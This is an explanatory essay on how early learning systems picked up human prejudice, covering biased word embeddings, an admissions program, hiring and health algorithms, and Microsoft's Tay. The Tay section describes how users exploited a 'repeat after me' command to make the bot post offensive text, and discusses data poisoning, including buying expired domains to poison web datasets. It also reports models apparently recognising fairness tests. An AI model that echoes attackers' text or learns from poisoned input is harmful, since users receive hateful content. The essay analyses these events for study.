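# How early learning systems picked up human prejudice from data, before large language models

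## What the early cases were taken to show, and how to test it

In March 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter, began posting racist messages within hours of its release. A company spokesperson, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". Later that year, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) reported that a standard language program linked European-American names with pleasant words and African-American names with unpleasant ones. The program had learned from ordinary web text, without any such coordinated effort.

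Both programs learned from examples that people had produced, and both picked up a human prejudice. The Tay story suggests that somebody fed a program bad examples and that a more careful company would have avoided the embarrassment. But the result about names suggests that a program that learns from people picks up their faults along with their knowledge, no matter who supplies the examples. Writers have often treated the two cases as alike. A thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), lists the language program and Tay a few lines apart as examples of how widely algorithms might discriminate. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) reports that some commentators saw Tay as a mirror of society and others as an early sign of a future in which users are helpless before their machines. The essay itself concludes that the outcome followed from design choices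 and was not inevitable.

These cases come from before large language models, the programs behind present-day chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of text and can do many tasks. The period has no sharp end, but roughly 2020 is a sensible cutoff. In December 2020 Google forced out Timnit Gebru, the co-lead of its ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of such models, and MIT Technology Review (2020) was already describing them as a line of research core to Google's business. A few later systems are grouped with the earlier ones because their makers still used the older methods.

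### How a program learns from people

A programmer can write a rule for sorting mail, such as putting any message that mentions a lottery in the spam folder. A learning program instead gets its rule from examples, called training data, which might be ten thousand messages that readers have already sorted. A procedure adjusts a large set of numbers inside the program until its answers match the readers' answers as often as possible, and the program then uses those numbers to sort new messages. The procedure tends to use any pattern in the examples that helps predict the answers, without checking why the pattern is there.

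A program can learn a pattern even from writers who disapproved of it. Harald Korneliussen, a reader, made this point in a comment on *Language necessarily contains human biases*, the blog post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy in which Narayanan announced the study of names. A text that rants about the association between men and programming would probably strengthen that association in a program that learned from it, because the program counts how often the words appear together, whether or not the text criticizes the association.

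Human examples reached the early systems from three sources, one of which was records of decisions. A program trained on an employer's ratings of past applicants learns to predict what the raters thought of the applicants, which may differ from how good the applicants were. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives similar examples, such as using arrests to measure crime or a doctor's prescription of pain medication to measure a patient's pain.

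Conversation was another source. A chatbot can learn from old exchanges between people or from the people talking to it. In the second case, the examples come from strangers, who may know that the program is learning and teach it offensive things for fun.

The third source was general text. A large body of such text, such as news or web pages, is called a corpus, and most of its writers weren't trying to teach a machine anything. Word embeddings are built from this kind of text. An embedding is a table that gives each word a list of numbers, called its vector, so that words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Bryson (2017), answering common questions about the study of names, gave the example "I need to go home and feed my", which can come before "cat" or "dog" but not before "justice".

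### Bias and prejudice

Caliskan and colleagues use "bias" to mean any regularity that a learner picks up and relies on. The association of flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones is a bias, and so is the association of "nurse" with "she". Prejudice is bias that people judge harmful or unjust. Princeton CITP's post divides biases into prejudices, facts about the world (including those caused by past injustice) and harmless associations, and adds that algorithms have no good way to tell them apart.

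Suresh and Guttag use "bias" more narrowly, for an unintended or potentially harmful property of the data, which is closer to everyday speech. They complain that the phrase "biased data" covers too many different faults to help anyone fix them. The advantage of the wider sense is that we can call a regularity in a program a bias without implying that it is wrong.

That further step requires a judgement that the data cannot supply. The association between gender and occupation does harm in a program that scores job applicants, as Caliskan and colleagues point out, but a historian needs it in a program that reads old job advertisements to infer whether men or women did the work. Women were 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and Suresh and Guttag ask whether image search results for "CEO" should match that figure. They would leave the answer to the people it affects,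 and they mention that Google had recently changed its results to show more women. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes explicit that a gap between groups in the data, such as the gap between men's and women's average incomes, counts as the residue of injustice only for someone who already believes the groups should not differ there. Someone who takes the record at face value will call the same gap a legitimate difference.

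### The two claims

The inheritance claim is that a system that learns its abilities from ordinary human data also picks up human flaws. People have made a stronger and a weaker version of this claim, sometimes in the same paper.

The strong form of the claim is that any learner that becomes competent will unavoidably have these flaws. Caliskan and colleagues wrote that if AI is to draw on the knowledge that culture has stored in language, "it will inevitably inherit human-like prejudices". Bryson made a broader claim in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Computer Science*, that AI cannot be better than human intelligence "because it's bounded by us". The argument behind this is that a word's associations are its meaning, so no human or machine could learn one without the other. Because the strong form covers every possible competent learner, one good counterexample would refute it.

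The weak form of the claim is that learning programs pick up prejudice unless someone acts to prevent it. A program that works well and shows no prejudice is consistent with this if someone had to work to keep the prejudice out. A program that learned from ordinary data without any precautions and picked up no prejudice would count against it.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan did not keep to the strong form. They advise developers to choose corpora with "as little prejudice as possible", which makes sense only if developers have some choice over the amount. In the title of their first draft, they claimed that meanings derived from text "necessarily contain human biases", but they later dropped the word "necessarily". In the abstract published in the journal *Science*, they wrote that applying machine learning to ordinary language "results in human-like semantic biases", without calling them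 inevitable.

The opposing view, the data-selection claim, is that the flaws came from particular users, texts or labels, and that a better choice of data would have avoided them. MIT Media Lab's *Norman* is a very clear example of this view. Researchers trained a program to write image captions, using captions from a Reddit forum devoted to death, and compared its responses to Rorschach inkblots with those of a standard captioning program. They concluded that when people call an algorithm unfair, the cause is often "the biased data that was fed to it". The demonstration is sound but limited, because the researchers deliberately chose a morbid source to get morbid captions, and so it doesn't show what a program learns from everyone else's writing.

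Yann LeCun of Facebook argued along the same lines in June 2020, about a program that turned blurred photographs into sharp faces and had turned a pixelated Barack Obama into a white man. The Gradient collected the exchange. LeCun put the result down to training pictures that mainly showed white people, and wrote that the same system, trained on a dataset from Senegal, would make everyone look African. This is an odd advertisement for better data, since the new choice only swaps one skew for another. (LeCun also suggested evening out the categories during training, which is a more promising remedy, though critics replied that it is an algorithmic choice and no longer just a matter of data.)

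The data selection claim contradicts the strong form of the inheritance claim but is compatible with the weak form. Prejudice could be what ordinary data yield by default, and careful selection could be the way to counteract it. Much then depends on what "badly chosen" means. Suresh and Guttag distinguish representation bias, which arises when a dataset has too few examples from some part of the population that will use the system, from historical bias, which exists "even given perfect sampling" because the problem lies in the world that the data describe. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, shows representation bias, with about 45% of its images from the United States and 1% from China. Poor selection clearly explains that shortage of Chinese images. But a critic who blames poor selection for historical bias is asking for data unlike what people ordinarily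 produce, which concedes most of the weak inheritance claim.

Both claims also overlook the faults that designers and learning procedures can add. Abeba Birhane, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lists the slogan "bias in, bias out" among the field's myths for this reason. Birhane recounts that Friedman and Nissenbaum had already distinguished three kinds of bias in 1996, namely bias that computer systems take over from social institutions, bias that comes from technical constraints, and bias that emerges only in use. LeCun agreed when pressed that data was not the only cause.

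### Four questions to put to each case

A prejudiced output does not show which claim is right. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* notes that an unrepresentative sample can produce correlations very similar to those that historical injustice leaves behind. Testing the claims therefore requires finding out where the data came from and what happens when someone changes them.

*Was the prejudice in ordinary data, or did someone put it there on purpose?* Deliberately feeding a learning system bad examples to change what it does is called data poisoning. A case of poisoning shows that the makers let strangers tamper with the system, but it is poor evidence of what the system would have learned from people's ordinary behavior. The answer can be mixed, because a few users may plant a remark and the program may then produce related remarks that nobody asked for.

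One test is whether a prejudice persists when the source of the data changes. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds pictures of women until the numbers are equal, and the detector improves. A colleague has a program that predicts the suitability of job candidates and seldom picks women. He copies her method and adds many more records of women, but nothing changes because the human ratings in the new records have the same slant as the old ones. His result does not prove that the program inherited its prejudice, since he only added more data of the same kind, and using a measure of actual qualifications might still fix the problem. For text, researchers can repeat a measurement on another corpus, as Caliskan and colleagues did with vectors from Google News. A prejudice that appears in every source is hard to attribute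 to any one of them, but sources can share a slant, and web pages and news stories are fairly similar.

The strong form predicts that removing a prejudiced association from a program will make it less competent. Caliskan and colleagues were sceptical of "debiasing", the practice of altering data, vectors or training to remove an unwanted association, and held that fighting prejudice in a program's basic representation of language "will necessarily hurt meaning and accuracy". Anyone can test this by removing an association and measuring how well the program still does its ordinary work. If it does as well as before, that is evidence against the strong form, but only if the association has really gone. Birhane cites a 2019 paper by Gonen and Goldberg which found that debiasing word embeddings mostly hid the bias, and a program that still contains the association has no reason to become less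 competent. The effect may also depend on the task. A program without the information that most nurses are women is worse at describing the workforce but perhaps no worse at finding synonyms.

*Does the system act on an association, or only encode it?* A word embedding is a table that has no effect until someone builds a program that uses it. Caliskan and colleagues describe a deliberately crude program that scores a film review by adding up how pleasant each word is. European-American names sit closer to the pleasant words than African-American names do, so changing a character's name would change the score. The harm in that example also depended on someone's decision to score reviews this way. Bryson proposed leaving the associations alone and placing explicit rules, which people could inspect, between them and the output. Such a rule could change "his tie" to "their tie" in a draft sentence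 about the typical programmer.

People seem able to do something similar. Caliskan and colleagues cite a 2016 laboratory study by Lee in which subjects' scores on the Implicit Association Test, which infers associations from how fast people pair concepts, did not predict how cooperatively they behaved. Tay did act, unlike a table of vectors, but a string of vile messages is not yet a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way. New America's essay objects to headlines that called the bot a neo-Nazi because they implied a more coherent ideology than it ever displayed.

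## Programs that copied past selection decisions

Prejudice passes most directly into a program when the program is built only to repeat decisions people have already made. The earliest well-known case is a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used for four years in the 1980s to decide which applicants to interview. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, described the case after an official inquiry had found the school guilty of discrimination.

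### St George's Hospital Medical School

The school turned down about three-quarters of its applicants on the written form alone, and reading the forms took a lot of time. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and himself an assessor, studied how he and his colleagues made their choices and wrote a program to make the same ones. He wanted to save work and hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors. In 1979 the computer and the human assessors both marked the applications, and according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* they agreed 90 to 95% of the time. Lowry and Macpherson give the same figure as a correlation with the panel's gradings rather than a rate of agreement. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

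That level of agreement is less impressive than it sounds, since a program that rejected everyone would have matched about 75% of the panel's decisions on whom to interview. The test also could not reveal discrimination, because it treated the panel's grade as the right answer. If the panel marked people down for their race, a version of the program that ignored race would have scored worse.

The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. It then gave worse scores to women and to anyone it had classed as non-Caucasian, whatever their academic record. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this by chance in November 1986 when he walked past an office where an administrator was processing applications. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls asking the administrator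 to enter the same applicant first as male and Caucasian, which gave a score of 19, and then as female and non-Caucasian, which gave 37. Higher scores were worse, and the administrator told him that only the first version of the applicant would get an interview. The 18-point difference fits the penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports from the inquiry, which were 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman.

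Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's law against racial discrimination. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination in its admissions. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their race or sex. The commission decided not to serve the school with a formal notice, and the school offered places to three people it had turned down. Many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and the commission criticised those who did for failing to report it. Collier writes, however, that one of them, the administrator, raised the matter internally in 1984 and that his manager told him to keep it confidential.

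When an internal committee looked at the program, Franglen argued that its rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference. Lowry and Macpherson accepted that the rules came from this data. They wrote that the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system, because its decisions closely matched the panel's. The match alone doesn't prove this, since the program and the panel disagreed on 5 to 10% of cases and 60 applicants are only 3% of 2,000. In principle, the panel could have interviewed all 60. The conclusion is still likely, given how Franglen built the program and Collier's testimony that many of the staff were racist and sexist. St George's also had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, though such percentages mean little without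 knowing who applied.

Whether the program counts as a learning system depends on how important automation is to the definition. Franglen adjusted the weights by hand, whereas a learning procedure would have adjusted them automatically, but in both cases the weights come from training data. The bigger difference is that someone had to write the step that sorted applicants by race, and that person could see the prejudice. When Collier told Franglen that the program was illegal and had to stop, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse", which suggests that he knew about the penalty and had already reduced it. The case is therefore good evidence that imitating a prejudiced panel reproduces the prejudice, but we can't tell from it whether a learning procedure would have found the pattern unaided.

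### Amazon's hiring tool

From 2014, a team at Amazon built programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) reported on the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on five people who knew it. The team made 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms that had appeared on past applicants' résumés. The training data were résumés that people, mostly men, had sent to the company over ten years.

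By 2015 the company had realised that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as writing in various programming languages. This makes some sense, because a skill that everybody lists doesn't help to tell applicants apart. But it left the models relying on things like style, and they favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

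The team edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said the models could still discriminate in other ways. Many of the 50,000 terms would have correlated with an applicant's sex, and the team had neutralised only a few. At St George's, by contrast, anybody with access to the program could have deleted the 15-point penalty.

Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017 because executives had lost hope in the project. Prejudice was only one reason, as the programs also often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and their results were close to random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations, so it is unclear whether any applicant lost a job because of it.

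The case is weaker evidence for the inheritance claim than it may appear, because these programs picked up the flaw without becoming very competent. Dastin also reports what the models learned from but not what they were supposed to predict. If they predicted which applicants Amazon had hired, a penalty on "women's" would suggest that recruiters had picked applicants with that word on their résumés less often than others with similar résumés. Adding more résumés from women would then not have helped, for the same reason it did not help the imaginary hiring program that Suresh and Guttag describe. If the models instead scored how closely a new résumé resembled the old ones, the shortage of women could have produced the penalty without any prejudice from recruiters, and a more balanced set of résumés might have removed it.

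### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Hospitals and insurers in the United States use programs to find patients who need extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, these programs score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, with records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The researchers knew what the algorithm predicted and could see its inputs and results. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of risk scores for its program of extra care. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

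At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Around the cutoff for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' 3.8. In a simulation, the researchers replaced the healthiest White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

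The algorithm predicted how much money each patient would cost in the following year. It did not use race as an input or copy anyone's decisions about who deserved care. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But cost is a poor measure of need. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues mention several possible reasons for this, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, a program that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

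In machine learning, the label is the outcome a program learns to predict. The researchers trained three new programs on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The share in the simulation was 46.5%, but the simulation used patients' actual health, which no program can know in advance.

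Changing the label made the program somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs when the program was trained to predict cost, and 12.1% when it was trained to predict health. How much this matters depends on what one thinks the program was for. Saving money was part of the purpose, so predicting cost made some sense, and it was standard in the industry.

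The doctors who made the final decisions corrected very little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking people at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and enrolling the same number by predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2%. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer then confirmed the finding on national data covering more than 3.5 million patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer tried a label that combined cost with health, which removed more than four-fifths of the bias on one measure.

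### Choosing what to predict

A program that accurately imitates human decisions also reproduces any discrimination in them. Suppose a panel marks every applicant with a foreign surname 15 points lower than an equally good applicant with an English one. A program that ignores surnames will be off by 15 points for each applicant with a foreign surname, so a programmer or learning procedure trying to reduce these errors will end up adding the penalty. Leaving race or sex out of the inputs doesn't prevent this if something else on the form reveals it, as surnames did at St George's and vocabulary did at Amazon.

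This is decent support for the weak form of the inheritance claim. A program fitted to the ordinary records of an ordinary medical school came out prejudiced, though nobody there had tampered with the records or looked for unusually bad ones.

Someone also had to choose the panel's grades as the thing to predict, and this was a choice about data. A defender of the data-selection claim can fairly say that the school picked the wrong target, but it is less clear what the right one would have been. The hospital's records contained several usable labels for the same patients. A medical school might prefer to predict who will do well as a student, but it has results only for the people it admitted. St George's interviewed about a quarter of its applicants and made offers to roughly 70% of those, so it would have had no student results for more than 80% of applicants. A better label can also keep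 some of the old problem. A count of chronic conditions depends partly on whether patients saw a doctor who diagnosed them, and Black patients' lower use of care was what distorted the cost figures.

From 2013 to 2019, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a machine-learning admissions system called GRADE, which was trained on past admissions, according to AI Incident Database's *Automated admissions screening systems*.

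### Résumé screening by current models

Employers can now ask a large language model to judge a résumé without training anything on their own past decisions. Any prejudice then has to come from the general text the model learned from or from post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how the model answers. Researchers test for it much as Collier tested the program at St George's, by changing who the applicant appears to be and keeping the rest of the application the same.

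Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of job applicants, using distinctively Black and White names from earlier experiments on human employers, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose applicants with White-sounding names for a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. A large field experiment with American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the thirteen models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while the later models either favoured women or showed no gender gap.

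Gao and colleagues think post-training is the likely cause, first overcorrecting the pattern in the original text and then settling closer to neutral. In *Auditing large language models*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues also found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and they offer post-training as a hypothesis. Comparing finished models can't confirm this explanation, because models from different years differ in many other ways. The audit by Gao and colleagues also includes only one model from before 2024, GPT-3.5-turbo.

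Newer models look even closer to neutral. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference after statistical correction. In hiring, the models' shortlisting rates for Black and White applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points, within the margin of error.

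The models may have detected that they were being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them the same application under four different names, the models ranked all four equally every time, and when asked what the request was for, they usually called it a test of fairness or bias. So the researchers also hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. The models then gave that description only 2% of the time, and their rankings still showed no detectable racial preference. Being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as, or more than, any demographic difference in the study.

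Results also depend on what a model is asked to do. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for each applicant instead of deciding whether to interview them. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with identical work history, education and skills. On average, every model estimated salaries about 1 to 3% higher for the men. Part of the gap came from names, titles and pronouns. The rest came from words like "empathetic" for the women and "decisive" for the men, which the researchers had included to reflect how people often write about candidates. Amazon's models had similarly favoured masculine verbs. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context to the hiring task produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour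 of Black and female candidates.

These gaps pose a problem for the strong form of the inheritance claim. A model that learned from human writing but favours applicants whom human employers tend to pass over may well be unfair, but it has not simply copied the employers' prejudice.

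## Microsoft's Tay: what it repeated and what it learned

St George's and Amazon built their programs from old records, while Tay took in text from members of the public who knew they were talking to a bot. Some of them badly wanted it to misbehave. It is hard to show that Tay learned anything racist from its users, though writers often present it as the textbook case of a program that picked up racism from people.

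Tay could have sent an offensive message because a user ordered it to repeat one, because it put one together from material it held before its release, or because it had stored a phrase from one user and later produced it for another. The popular story depends on the third explanation, which has less evidence than either of the others.

### What Microsoft built

Microsoft's research division and its Bing team released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016, on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Tay wrote in the style of a 19-year-old American woman. According to OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*, Microsoft aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24 because they were the main users of mobile chat services. A spokeswoman told CNN (2016) that Tay was just for entertainment, although anything it learned would "inform future products". Microsoft already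 had a popular chatbot in China, XiaoIce, and wanted to see whether the idea would work in the United States.

For Tay, Microsoft had mined what it called "relevant public data", with the names removed, and employed a writing staff that included improvisational comedians. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported that the company described the public data as "modeled, cleaned, and filtered". According to New America, Tay also had prepared answers on sensitive subjects such as the death of Eric Garner, whom police had put in a chokehold in 2014.

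Microsoft also promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. When BuzzFeed News asked how, the Microsoft employee it was interviewing replied, "That's part of the special sauce". The promise could mean several things. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record conversations to tailor its language to each person. CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* listed details that the bot would keep about a user, such as a nickname, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status. Remembering these details would not change Tay's conversations with anyone else. Microsoft might also have meant that its engineers would study the conversations and build a better version later. Or Tay could have added users' sentences to a common store and drawn on them within minutes when talking to somebody else. Without such a store, trolls could hardly have corrupted Tay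 for everyone in a single day.

Microsoft has never named the public data or explained what Tay did with its conversations. CIO reported that the company might keep anonymised conversations for up to a year, so it probably had the logs needed to trace an offensive phrase to whoever typed it first and check whether it later turned up in a stranger's chat. Outsiders have had to work from the tweets people saved before Microsoft deleted them.

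### 23 March, hour by hour

Tay sent over 96,000 tweets in the 16 hours between its first and last messages, about 100 a minute. The Verge reported that Tay signed off just past midnight, so its first message must have gone out around eight in the morning. The early tweets were banter and lame jokes.

At 11:00 somebody started a thread called "Tay - New AI from Microsoft" on /pol/, a section of the anonymous message board 4chan whose users like to provoke anyone they consider respectable. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, reconstructed these events from 4chan and Twitter posts for his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He found that the /pol/ users baited the bot more or less at random for nearly six hours. It amused them, but they showed no sign of knowing how the bot worked. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered by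 accident that the phrase "repeat after me" made Tay repeat whatever came next. Five minutes later, someone had posted instructions on 4chan, with an example showing that it worked.

Thomas does not give a time zone. If his times are Eastern, as The Verge's midnight seems to be, the trick was public for a little over seven hours before Tay signed off. If they are Pacific, which he used for the updates to his post, it was public for a little over four. Either way, more than half of Tay's day had already passed. This could help to sort the tweets, since any sent before the 4chan instructions were posted could not have resulted from them, but the published accounts rarely give the time of an offensive tweet. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) puts the first ones "only a few hours" after the launch, which could be before or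 after the trick was discovered.

On Thursday morning, as Microsoft deleted tweets, it explained that Tay was a machine learning project and that "as it learns", some of its responses were inappropriate (Ingram, 2016, *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*). Later reports that day, including Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016), carried a different statement, in which Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills".

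Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised on Friday in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that his team had filtered the data, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", in which a group of people "exploited a vulnerability". He took full responsibility and promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. Within two days, the company's explanation had shifted from the bot's learning to an exploit. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) pointed out that Lee never identified the vulnerability.

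Tay came back on 30 March. Microsoft said it had reactivated the account by mistake. The bot sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, according to Know Your Meme, and many of them were the same message, "You are too fast, please take a rest". Its tweets mentioned its own username, so it may have been answering itself. Microsoft then took it offline permanently.

### Echo on command

Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the computer security blog flyingpenguin, noticed the "repeat after me" trick when he first saw Tay post pro-Nazi statements. As he describes it in *Repeat After Me* (2016), a user typed the phrase, Tay replied that it would do its best, the user typed something offensive, and Tay posted it back. The user could then screenshot only the last tweet, so that the statement seemed to be Tay's own. Ottenheimer compares this to recording your own voice on tape, playing it back, and announcing that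 your companion is alive.

Tay did not need to learn from what users typed in order to repeat it. The trick worked on the first try with any text, and it would have worked just as well on a bot trained only on cookbooks.

Dictation also seems to account for much of the worst material. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told it to repeat. Ottenheimer goes further, writing that he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the cause was "almost always" dictation. But he gives no count, doesn't explain how he did the analysis, and describes the examples he posted as a small, non-random sample. He also cites The Verge as reaching the same conclusion, but its article also describes offensive tweets that nobody had dictated.

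It is less certain where the command came from. Thomas argues that software built for chat isn't normally good at obeying orders, so a developer probably wrote the command as a fixed rule for early tests and nobody took it out. In a follow-up, *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (Exploring Possibility Space, 2016), he traced it to ALICE, a free chatbot whose rules pair a phrase from the user with a set reply. A version of ALICE's rules dating back to 2001 has entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this".

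This is weak evidence that Tay contained ALICE's code. In that version, "repeat after me" produces a refusal to play word games, and when Thomas tried the phrase on a live copy of ALICE, he got three dots. Only "repeat this" produced an echo. Chatbot programmers had long been writing rules of this kind, so it is plausible that somebody wrote one for Tay. Ottenheimer calls Thomas's work "scientific proof", but Thomas warned his readers that he had no access to Tay's code or test results, that he was extrapolating, and that he might be wrong.

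### Replies that nobody dictated

During an unremarkable chat with Tay, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas found the exchange in Google's saved copy of the Twitter thread and confirmed that nobody had used the echo command. The exchange is therefore better evidence than most surviving examples, which are screenshots without the preceding messages.

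Thomas thought Tay's remark about Gervais looked like a typical computer-generated sentence. In his view, the program had picked up that Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism often appear together in a large body of text, and had combined them in a sentence about Gervais where they made no sense. If the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, he suggests, Tay might have replied that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. On this reading, nobody had to teach Tay the association deliberately, because people arguing about religion online often bring up Hitler's supposed atheism.

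The source of other replies is less clear. New America recounts that when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered, "It was made up". A troll could have taught Tay this reply, or it could have come from Holocaust denial in the public data. It could also have been a stock answer to questions about whether something happened, which would be just as offensive to read but would not express a view of the Holocaust.

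The Verge noticed that Tay contradicted itself. When users tweeted the name "Bruce Jenner" at it, Tay called Caitlyn Jenner "a hero" and "a stunning, beautiful woman" in one reply, and in another complained that she "isn't a real woman yet she won woman of the year?" The Verge reported that no user had asked Tay to repeat either phrase. Within 15 hours, Tay also called feminism a cult and a cancer and declared that it loved feminism. Such contradictions would be expected from a program that borrows remarks from many people who disagree. The remark about the award reads like something a person had already tweeted when the award was in the news. But users could also have supplied both sides that day, and the tweets alone don't show which happened.

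Tay's replies about Gamergate, an online campaign of harassment against women in the video game industry, probably came from Microsoft's staff. After some users tried for a while to teach the bot to support Gamergate, it began to answer questions on the subject with nearly identical messages, such as "Gamer Gate sux. All genders are equal and should be treated fairly." The Washington Post took this as a sign that the team, which included an editorial staff, had begun to step in. Thomas thought a rule against trolling had overridden the ordinary chat software. If the Post is right, someone at Microsoft was correcting Tay's replies about Gamergate hours before the company switched it off.

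### Whether the trolls poisoned Tay

In data poisoning, a program learns from an attacker's examples, and the effect appears later, when the attacker is no longer telling it what to do. Repeating an attacker's vile message is not data poisoning, because the effect ends with that reply.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a clearer example, in which investigators could examine the poisoned samples themselves. Somebody used a tool to make many altered copies of a piece of ransomware and submitted them to a platform where security companies share virus samples. Some of the copies could not run, but they still counted as members of the same ransomware family. The catalogue also describes an attack that researchers showed to be feasible on large collections of web data. Many of these collections are lists of web addresses, so someone can buy an expired domain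 on the list and replace its content. The researchers found enough domains for sale to poison ten popular datasets.

Ftrain explained in 2016 how something similar could have happened to Tay. The bot supposedly copied pieces of what people wrote into a database of stock phrases and rearranged them to imitate speech, so users could feed it lines that it would later repeat to others. If Tay worked this way, a search of its tweets should find distinctive phrases that appeared first in a troll's message and later in Tay's replies to people who had not asked for them.

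Thomas at first believed that Tay had taken the dictated text into its language software, where it could remix the words in later conversations, and that it would use them more the more the trolls talked to it. After some searching, he withdrew the claim in an update to the same post. He had found no evidence that Tay reused any of the text later, and it seemed to him that Tay had only repeated it immediately after the command. He still thought a chatbot could be poisoned, and quoted a developer who had used his own logs to trace his bot's racism to one vicious user.

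IEEE Spectrum came to the opposite conclusion. It acknowledged the echo command but added that Tay had "internalized some of the language" of the trolls and repeated it unprompted. Its example was the tweet about Gervais, but it cited no earlier message in which a troll had told Tay something about Hitler and atheism, which it would need to show reuse. Thomas used the same tweet to illustrate how a program with a large corpus ordinarily works. His explanation is also a guess, since nobody outside Microsoft has seen the corpus, but it accounts for the tweet's odd sentence construction.

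MITRE added Tay to its catalogue in October 2020. In its account, attackers used the "repeat after me" command to skew Tay's dataset, and the bot then repeated the offensive language unprompted to "innocent users". The July 2026 edition still says this but gives no example of a message to an innocent user. Its references include Lee's apology, which mentions neither the command nor any reuse, and the IEEE Spectrum article. Because MITRE cites that article, its agreement with it is weak confirmation. That leaves the Gervais tweet and a few others like it as the public evidence for reuse.

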